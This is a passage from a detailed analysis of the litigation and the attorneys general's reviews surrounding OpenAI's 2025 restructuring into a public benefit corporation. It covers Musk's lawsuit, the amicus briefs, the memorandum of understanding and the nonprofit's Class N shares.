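
Musk and Zilis accused OpenAI of self-dealing, or doing business with companies in which its directors had a financial interest. California's Corporations Code allows the attorney general to sue over this. If the attorney general is a party to the case, so can the charity, a current member, director or officer, or anyone the attorney general has authorised. Musk and Zilis were none of these, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim, holding that having once been members was not enough. Aprill and colleagues had expected former directors to face a similar problem in Delaware.

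The judge let Musk pursue the charitable trust claim as a settlor, the person who puts property into a trust. Settlors cannot enforce charitable trusts under the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an older summary of American trust law, but they can under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, which some California authorities have followed. She accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion because of "the modern trend in that direction".

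So a donor could sue on one legal theory, but two former directors could not on another. That is an odd way to police a charity, since former directors usually know much more than donors about what happened inside it. It also meant the case depended on Musk's emails and money, and only indirectly on what the nonprofit owed everyone else.

### Encode's brief and Delaware's notice

In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen the restructuring until a trial. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that without the order he will suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order is in the public interest. Federal courts in California can accept a weaker showing on one point if another is strong.

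Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), which addressed the public interest, on 27 December, the day OpenAI announced its plan. An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party to the case but offers to help the court. Encode backed only the part of Musk's motion that would stop the restructuring and took no side on his antitrust claims.

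Encode objected that a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, an objection Not For Private Gain also made later. Encode also cited section 365(b) of Delaware's PBC statute, which says directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the stated public benefit. Encode said OpenAI's promised duty to humanity would therefore "evaporate".

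This is right about enforceable duties. Encode went further by asking how a for-profit company that must seek a return could legally stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it, as the OpenAI Charter promises. A PBC's directors can weigh the public benefit, so they might be able to defend such a decision in court. The more serious difficulty is that shareholders would have strong reasons to prevent it, and OpenAI had not explained how it would keep the promise.

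Encode also found a power that most other critics had missed. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published old text messages in a post about Musk. In one from October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". By that description, the nonprofit's board could have not only halted a release but also cancelled the investors' and employees' stakes, removing the main financial reason for resisting a halt.

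The evidence for this power is a text message, not a contract, and the agreement that would confirm it was not public. It is also hard to imagine a board using the power, since the board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023 could not stop him from returning as chief executive. The threat could still be useful even if no board carried it out, but investors in a PBC with ordinary shares would not face it. Encode was surely correct that the December plan left no room for it.

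Encode then argued that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price, four months before Not For Private Gain did. It based this argument on statements by OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI had warned investors that money might mean little after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are true, a charity that sells its control would receive money just when money might stop mattering. A sceptic about AGI can reject the premise, but OpenAI was poorly placed to do so because it and Altman had made those statements.

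OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to the brief, but the judge accepted it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also filed one to tell the court that her office was reviewing the plan. Her filing mattered more than Encode's argument because she could object to the restructuring in her own right, without relying on Musk's emails or his standing.

### The ruling of March 2025

Musk had asked the court to forbid pressure on investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, any step towards converting OpenAI into a for-profit business, and deals with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. On 4 March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests.

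The antitrust requests failed. xAI offered newspaper articles as proof that OpenAI had told investors to boycott competitors, but could not produce an investor to confirm this. Altman denied it in a sworn statement, saying OpenAI had only told certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. The two people who had linked the boards, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, had both left OpenAI's board before Musk filed the motion. The fourth request failed along with the self-dealing claim.

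The request to stop the conversion was a much closer question. No signed agreement set out the terms of Musk's donations, so he relied on emails. In June 2015, Altman described his plans for a nonprofit and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In September 2017, as the founders discussed a for-profit structure, Musk told them either to leave and start something themselves or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

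Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of the promises Musk alleged. She found the emails "highly suggestive", but thought they did not show by themselves that Musk was likely to win. OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. She called the question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She sided with Musk on every other question, provided that a trust existed. Given the purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, she accepted that an injunction would benefit the public if the conversion put those purposes at risk. She saw nothing unfair in temporarily holding OpenAI to its existing form, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm".

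The judge thought the issue important enough to offer a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the conversion claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, if the parties set aside the rest of the case. The full case would probably not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

Some observers therefore considered the ruling a victory for Musk. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School, who took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) pointed to the internal documents and testimony that an early trial would give Musk, and predicted the ruling would make investors wary.

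Investors were willing to fund OpenAI, but they protected themselves. OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank that same month, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to complete its transition by the end of the year to secure the round.

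Grundfest's reading is fair about the trust, but "toss-up" is a modest finding, and the encouraging passages all depend on it. The judge also recognised a narrower irreparable harm than the one Encode feared. She agreed with Musk's lawyers, who had described the harm as an abuse of donations and tax deductions. She did not discuss whether a board that no longer ran the company could stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

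### What the former employees told the court

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton and Todor Markov, asked to file a brief. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, who also signed the Not For Private Gain letter, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Goldman reported that most had worked in AI safety, alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or policy, and some had led research or policy teams.

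The former employees' brief is most useful for its account of what OpenAI told its staff. They said executives repeatedly described the nonprofit's control as "critical" to the mission. At an all-hands meeting in late 2020, Altman reportedly said the nonprofit's oversight was critical to putting safety and broad benefits to society ahead of short-term financial gains (Firstpost, *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*, 2025).

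The signatories said that OpenAI also used its structure to recruit people, especially those who worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some of these recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI honest. If that is right, the promise of nonprofit control helped OpenAI hire scarce safety researchers over competitors that made no such promise.

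Markov added a three-page declaration about his own experience. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman at first denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his involvement. He inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that the OpenAI Charter was a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff while "providing no real check" on the company.

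The non-disparagement agreements are documented, but the conclusion about the Charter is one man's inference. Goldman noted that he had gone to work for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But he told her that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also said his position had nothing to do with Musk.

Markov's declaration is in tension with the brief it accompanied. The signatories argued that nonprofit control was a crucial safeguard that the court should protect. If the Charter never restrained anyone, it is less clear what the public would lose without that control. The best way to reconcile the two is probably the argument in Not For Private Gain that someone might still enforce a duty OpenAI's leaders have ignored.

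It is also unclear how many employees shared these views. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave when the board used its power in November 2023. The twelve former employees, who mostly worked on safety, can reliably describe what executives told them, but not how much the typical engineer cared.

In the legal part of the brief, the signatories argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role. They said this would also breach the trust of the employees, donors and others who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments. They argued that OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to help a safety-conscious rival, because shareholders would want it to race to catch up instead, "potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

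The argument about incentives is the most convincing because it doesn't require anybody to have lied. The argument about broken trust is stronger morally than legally. A researcher who turned down Google because of a promise may have a real grievance, but it would be her own and would not prove that Musk's donations had created a trust.

OpenAI said in a statement that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a PBC. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI had the same structure.

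The reply does not address the signatories' complaint, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. Under the plan OpenAI had published, it would lose control. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI does not help much either, since neither company began as a charity's subsidiary and so neither had a charity's control to give up.

In a later order on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. Her decision was reasonable, because parties normally prove facts through witnesses whom the other side can question, and she had already ruled on the injunction, the motion to which the brief would have been most relevant. The brief is still good evidence of how OpenAI described itself to its own staff, but no judge has tested it.

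### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI countersued Musk the same week the former employees filed their brief, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow the company down. It later used the lawsuit to demand information from some of its other critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticised the restructuring, and several other nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation.

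Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk did not fund Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing it. He also said subpoenas are a routine part of litigation.

Kwon was partly right. Musk had obvious commercial reasons to hurt OpenAI, and it would have been relevant if he had secretly paid for supposedly independent opposition. But Encode had already told the court that neither side's lawyers had written any of its brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it. OpenAI was entitled to doubt this and ask a few questions about money. Messages with legislators about state AI policy are much harder to connect to a dispute over Musk's donations. Joshua Achiam,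 then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode didn't seem great.

Answering a subpoena is a trivial burden for OpenAI but a considerable one for a group with a handful of staff. Since the public can't sue to enforce the nonprofit's duties, it relies on such groups to bring problems to the attorneys general. Even if OpenAI only wanted to learn about Musk, its demands gave these groups a reason to keep quiet.

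### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began on 27 April 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI had completed the restructuring about six months earlier, so Musk had to ask the court to reverse it rather than prevent it. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and make OpenAI pay its own nonprofit more than $130 billion. Other press reports put the claim at $150 billion.

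The jurors heard three weeks of testimony and saw hundreds of pages of emails, texts and diaries, some of which concerned the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the mission had not changed, that the nonprofit's board still ran the organisation, and that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The law professors John Coates (Harvard) and Daniel Hemel (New York University) told the jury that they saw no problem with the for-profit company that OpenAI had formed in partnership with Microsoft. They said the company had generated value for the nonprofit, which CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put at around $200 billion. That value is a good answer to a claim that someone had looted the charity, but it does not show that the nonprofit kept control of its business.

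On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, adopted it immediately. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explained. The central question was when Musk knew enough to sue. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. OpenAI said he had known about plans for a for-profit since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself. Gold and Delouya reported that the jury found he was aware of the conduct by 2021.

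The emails that had helped Musk in March 2025 probably hurt him here. His September 2017 ultimatum is good evidence that he wanted a nonprofit, but it also shows that he suspected the founders of wanting something else, seven years before he sued.

After the verdict, both sides made claims it did not support. William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said the jury had confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had decided only that Musk sued too late. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and he was right that neither the judge nor the jury had ruled on the merits. But he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which he had not proved.

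No court has ruled on whether the restructuring was lawful. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers decided only that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. The 2026 verdict was based on what Musk knew years before OpenAI restructured, so it does not settle whether the nonprofit's directors breached their duty by agreeing to the October 2025 terms. It also does not seem to prevent an attorney general from raising that question, because the jury's finding was about Musk's own delay.

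Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of the conduct is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. Even if he won, the appeals court would most likely only revive his claims. Another court would still have to decide whether his donations had created a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it.

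## From the May 2025 reversal to the attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not face Musk's difficulties over standing to challenge the restructuring, and they achieved more in private talks than he did in court. On 5 May 2025, two months after a judge denied Musk's request for an injunction, OpenAI dropped the part of its December plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

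OpenAI (2025) announced the reversal in a short statement from Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, followed by a letter from Sam Altman to employees. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The rest of the plan stayed much as it was in December. The company would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. Taylor said the board decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

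Altman's letter mostly described what would change. OpenAI would give everyone ordinary stock and remove the caps on investors' returns, which Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* put at 100 times the investment. He argued that the caps made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is slightly odd, because if competition holds profits down, investors will rarely reach a cap and so lose little by keeping it. The caps matter most in the case Altman now thought unlikely, where one company captures most of the value of AGI.

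He also wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days wanted only a few trusted people to have AI, and that he now wanted everyone to have it. That is a reasonable view about who should benefit from the technology, but it fits awkwardly with nonprofit control, which protects people only if a few directors are willing to withhold a model from everyone else.

Investors accepted the new plan quickly, though Microsoft had not yet agreed. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Within two days he also said that SoftBank stood by its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, as The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported.

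### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI described its talks with the attorneys general as "constructive dialogue". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more bluntly attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both accounts are probably true, but the Delaware one is more informative about the nonprofit's board. Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the board would have given up control. The directors kept control after two officials with the power to sue them intervened, which does not suggest that the board would have insisted on it without that pressure.

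OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. A nonprofit's right to choose the company's directors can protect both the public and the existing directors from shareholders.

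Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and it was closer than the December plan. But the nonprofit's board had the power to manage the company, while a PBC is managed by its own board, so how close the new plan was to the existing structure depended on what OpenAI meant by control.

### What the announcement left undefined

OpenAI hadn't explained how the nonprofit would maintain control and advance its purpose. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who had written about OpenAI's structure in 2024, raised both questions in comments to Engadget. She understood from press reports that OpenAI planned to appoint all the directors of the operating business. She wanted to know whether that arrangement would be permanent, whether the board would choose its own successors, and whether investors would have a say.

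Michael Dorff, the UCLA expert on PBCs, said OpenAI could issue one class of stock with one vote per share and give the nonprofit a majority, which would put the nonprofit in charge "at least for a while". If the nonprofit held 51 of 100 shares and the company sold 20 new ones to investors, the nonprofit would have only 42.5 percent of the votes. Altman wrote in his letter that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars, so the company was likely to sell many new shares. Dorff thought control would be more stable if the nonprofit had its own class of stock, with either extra votes or, better still, the right to elect a majority of the board.

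OpenAI eventually did something similar to Dorff's last option. But a secure right to elect directors determines only who they are. Dorff also signed the letter that Not For Private Gain sent to the attorneys general on 12 May, which was about what those directors would have to do in office.

The May letter updated the group's list of six safeguards. It listed the loss of the profit caps, previously rumoured, as definite. The entries for putting the mission first and for a duty that the attorneys general could enforce changed from "no" to "no by default", since OpenAI could still write stronger terms into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The other three entries stayed the same. According to press reports, OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors.

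The signatories proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, with shareholders' interests subordinate. They also proposed that OpenAI adopt one of two ways to enforce that duty. It could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it had under the company's existing operating agreement, including the power to fire executives as well as directors. Or it could write into the certificate another enforcement system, as independent and robust as supervision by the attorneys general.

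This demand was more modest than the group's April request that the attorneys general halt the restructuring. The signatories now accepted that OpenAI might simplify its finances and still put the mission first, and were encouraged that the board had responded to criticism.

Bonta soon learned more from OpenAI's lawyers, who promised him in a letter of 15 May that the nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors, but wrote that "details remain to be determined". OpenAI had also recruited a commission to advise on how the nonprofit's charitable work could help communities. The commission's subject did not include how the nonprofit could restrain the company. One member was Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. The Endowment had signed the petition for a valuation six days before OpenAI announced the commission's members.

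By August the critics were asking for information instead of proposing terms. The organisers of Not For Private Gain, the Midas Project and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition published an open letter on 4 August with more than 100 signatories. According to Encode (2025), the signatories included more than 50 professors, nine former OpenAI employees and Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

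The letter asked OpenAI seven questions:

- Would it keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission first?
- Would the nonprofit lose power over the company?
- Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest?
- What would happen to the profits above investors' caps?
- Would OpenAI commercialise AGI?
- Would it stand by its Charter?
- Would it release the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company?

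The question about AGI was urgent because OpenAI was reportedly renegotiating Microsoft's rights to the technology. Futurism noted that the signatories also wanted to know whether OpenAI would compete with other companies that might reach AGI.

A company in the middle of a negotiation has an ordinary reason not to publish terms that may change, but that reason doesn't apply to the old operating agreement, which had been in force for years, or to the directors' existing financial interests. It is also weaker for a charity whose beneficiaries are the public, since only the attorneys general could act for them and were negotiating in private. In November, after the deal had closed, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had not disclosed details of the caps it had abolished.

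### The two reviews

Delaware's review became public before California's. The state dates its review from 9 October 2024, when OpenAI's plan was still known only from press reports. In a letter that month, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), Attorney General Jennings told OpenAI's lawyers that her office needed to see the terms of any conversion before it took place. She wrote that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration".

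Taylor replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value" for its stake. That might have satisfied an official who cared only about price, but when Jennings finished her review, her office said she had pursued three aims from the start: keeping the public safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and treating the nonprofit fairly in money and in access to technology. The emphasis on control made the review much more relevant to safety, but it may have come later than her office suggests, because the passages Axios quoted from her first letter are about assets.

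Jennings retained independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported on 29 May that she was looking for a bank to help with an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. She evidently thought a valuation was needed, even though OpenAI's lawyers had dismissed the petitioners' request for one. Her review was unusually active for Delaware, which has a reputation for leaving charities alone, but her announcement of the result contains no figures from Moelis.

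California's review is harder to date. In October 2025, Bonta said his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That would mean the review began around April 2024, about eight months before OpenAI published a plan and before his deputy's December 2024 letter asking about its assets. An early start is plausible because Public Citizen had been urging him to investigate since January 2024. He described a "robust investigation" and "extensive negotiations" but has said little about what the investigation found.

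On 5 September 2025, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington that week, Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company about its safeguards for young people. A 16-year-old Californian had died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents had sued OpenAI and Altman in August. There had also been a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," Bonta and Jennings wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

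Forty-four attorneys general had sent AI companies a general warning about children and chatbots on 25 August. Bonta and Jennings could go further because OpenAI is controlled by a charity. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. In their view, the mission covers harm from an existing chatbot as well as the dangers of a future AGI. If they are right, the nonprofit's directors can't leave an unsafe consumer product entirely to the company.

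Less than three weeks later, after talking to Altman and other OpenAI leaders, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response and the urgency of its changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The agreement he reached with OpenAI the following month has one sentence on the subject, which states that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It specifies no measure, deadline or standard, so a company already taking some measures could comply by continuing them. The clause is disappointing after such a stern letter, although both offices kept their ordinary powers to act on consumer harms.

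The negotiations ended soon afterwards. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October and signed a memorandum of understanding with California on 27 October. On 28 October, Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### What "no objection" means

An attorney general who thinks a charity is about to misuse its assets can sue to stop it. "No objection" means that the office has examined a transaction and does not intend to sue, based on the information it has. This is weaker than approval because it does not establish that the transaction is lawful or the best one available to the charity, and it does not prevent others with standing from suing.

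In the memorandum, the California Department of Justice (2025) made its promise conditional on the nonprofit's board approving the transaction and on the deal being financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. It also depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts and on no change in its business making the information it had provided out of date. The office wrote that it was relying solely on what OpenAI had told it, that it knew of no facts to the contrary, and that it "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

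California relied on OpenAI's account but did not vouch for it. That reliance gives OpenAI a strong reason to have told the truth, because a material falsehood would undermine the state's promise not to object.

The deal went ahead without a judge's approval because neither attorney general sued and neither side has pointed to a law that required it. California's statute on conversions covers only health facilities. If Bonta or Jennings had sued and then settled, the parties could have asked a court to adopt the settlement as an order. They negotiated instead, and the result was an agreement between a state and a charity. In California, a senior assistant attorney general and OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it.

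There is a good case for negotiating rather than suing. A lawsuit might have taken years, and the attorneys general might have lost. It was unclear which state's law applied. OpenAI's lawyers had written in a footnote to their May letter that arguments about the scope of Bonta's authority were "not profitably addressed" while the two sides were cooperating, and by negotiating he avoided having to win those arguments. A judge who found a breach of duty could have blocked the transaction, but would have been less likely to write detailed rules for a safety committee.

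Settling meant that nobody outside the negotiations could test the evidence. A trial would have required OpenAI to explain under oath why giving up the board's management power served humanity, and its critics might have learned what Moelis thought that power was worth. The settlement also set no precedent for other charities seeking a similar restructuring.

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right about the law, and the memorandum says that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. His description of the deal as hasty is harder to defend, since the reviews had lasted more than a year.

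The memorandum's emphasis on California's economy is a better reason for unease. Six of its nine introductory clauses are about OpenAI's jobs, taxes, growth and commitment to its home state. The first numbered term is that the nonprofit and the company will keep their headquarters there, which Bonta presented as one of his main achievements. This may be good for Californians, but the nonprofit is supposed to benefit all of humanity, and it makes no difference to most people whether OpenAI is in San Francisco or Texas. Bonta was bargaining for the headquarters and safety terms at the same time, and an official who wants a company to stay has some reason not to press it too hard. There is no evidence that he traded safety terms for the headquarters.

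### The outcome beside the earlier structures

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements. The table below follows its November 2025 comparison of the new structure with the two earlier ones. A warrant is a right to receive more shares later, in this case if the company's share price rises enough.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
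| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors, a shared power to remove them, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Can the attorneys general supervise? | Yes, through the nonprofit's management power | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the terms of the agreements |
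| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop and assist a safer rival survive? | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| What is its financial stake? | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | About $130 billion, or 26 percent, plus a warrant |
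| What is its charitable programme? | Little so far | Health care, education and science | $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI |

On safety and security, the October outcome looks much like the 2019 structure. On these issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. On everything else, the outcome looks more like the December plan, with a way of choosing directors that is more favorable to the nonprofit. Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission. Arguably, the same gap applies to decisions about how quickly to build the next model, unless someone at OpenAI classifies them as safety decisions.

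The entry for the promise to help a rival seems generous. The Charter survives, but California's memorandum requires the PBC only to publish it as a description of its principles. Delaware's announcement is slightly stronger and says the PBC will use those principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The old operating agreement expressly put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, so OpenAI would find it easier to ignore the promise now, even though the wording hasn't changed.

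The attorneys general obtained perhaps half of the changes that Not For Private Gain proposed in May. The group wanted the certificate to put the mission first in every decision, but it does so for only one category of decisions. The group also wanted the nonprofit to have power over both directors and executives, but the memorandum gives it power only over directors. The attorneys general did obtain a specific right to halt a model's release, which the group had not requested in May. That right is more useful than a general power over directors when a dangerous model is about to be released.

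### The first verdicts

Jennings presented the agreement as a success for safety, saying it had followed a "long and intensive negotiation" and would reinforce the guardrails around a powerful technology. She told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that Not For Private Gain quoted, that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta said the concessions he had won would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety, and that he would be "keeping a close eye" on the company. Neither claimed that the nonprofit had kept all of its former power.

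OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company had simplified its structure, that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", and that it now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Altman said on a call the same day that a stock market listing was the company's most likely path. A listing would bring in many more shareholders who had never agreed to treat their investment as something like a donation.

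Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*) that the nonprofit's safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. He wanted to see who would sit on it, how active they would be and how they were connected to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence. From the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said the company's influence over the nonprofit had not meaningfully changed.

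Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but, in the same sentence, described it as "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. It considered the loss of management power "a significant downgrade" from the 2019 structure. It praised the attorneys general for rescuing something from a plan that it thought should never have existed.

The group also listed five things to watch over the following year, most of which an outsider can check. It wanted directors who sat on both boards to manage their divided loyalties, and the nonprofit to appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise. It also wanted the nonprofit to have a qualified chief executive who was independent of the company, which in the group's view ruled out Altman. It said the safety committee should have full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors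 could not supervise thousands of employees alone. Finally, it wanted OpenAI to tell the public more, starting with the unpublished September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. He expected it to act like a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests. Public Citizen regards Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023 as the moment when the nonprofit lost control. The dismissal itself is the obvious counterexample to Weissman's view, but it's hard to call the episode a success for the board.

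These verdicts differ less than they seem to, because Not For Private Gain compared the legal powers in two plans, while Public Citizen asked whether the nonprofit's directors would use any power against the company. Not For Private Gain also raised this concern, saying that the right to hire and fire the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people exercising it were loyal mainly to the company. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the company.

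## The nonprofit's special shares and the directors who sit on both boards

The nonprofit chooses the company's directors through Class N common stock, a special class that only it holds. Because these shares are separate from its financial stake, the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of the company when the restructuring closed, cannot elect any directors.

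### What the Class N shares allow

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the nonprofit holds Class N shares. It can also remove them, but it shares that power with the other shareholders. OpenAI describes this as a right to replace directors "at any time".

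According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate of incorporation allows the company to issue 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion of preferred stock. The one extra share in the common stock total may be the Class N stock, since a single share would be enough to carry these rights.

The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval before it can:

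- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture financing usually means a merger or sale that gives the company new owners;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other shares with a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock;
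- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

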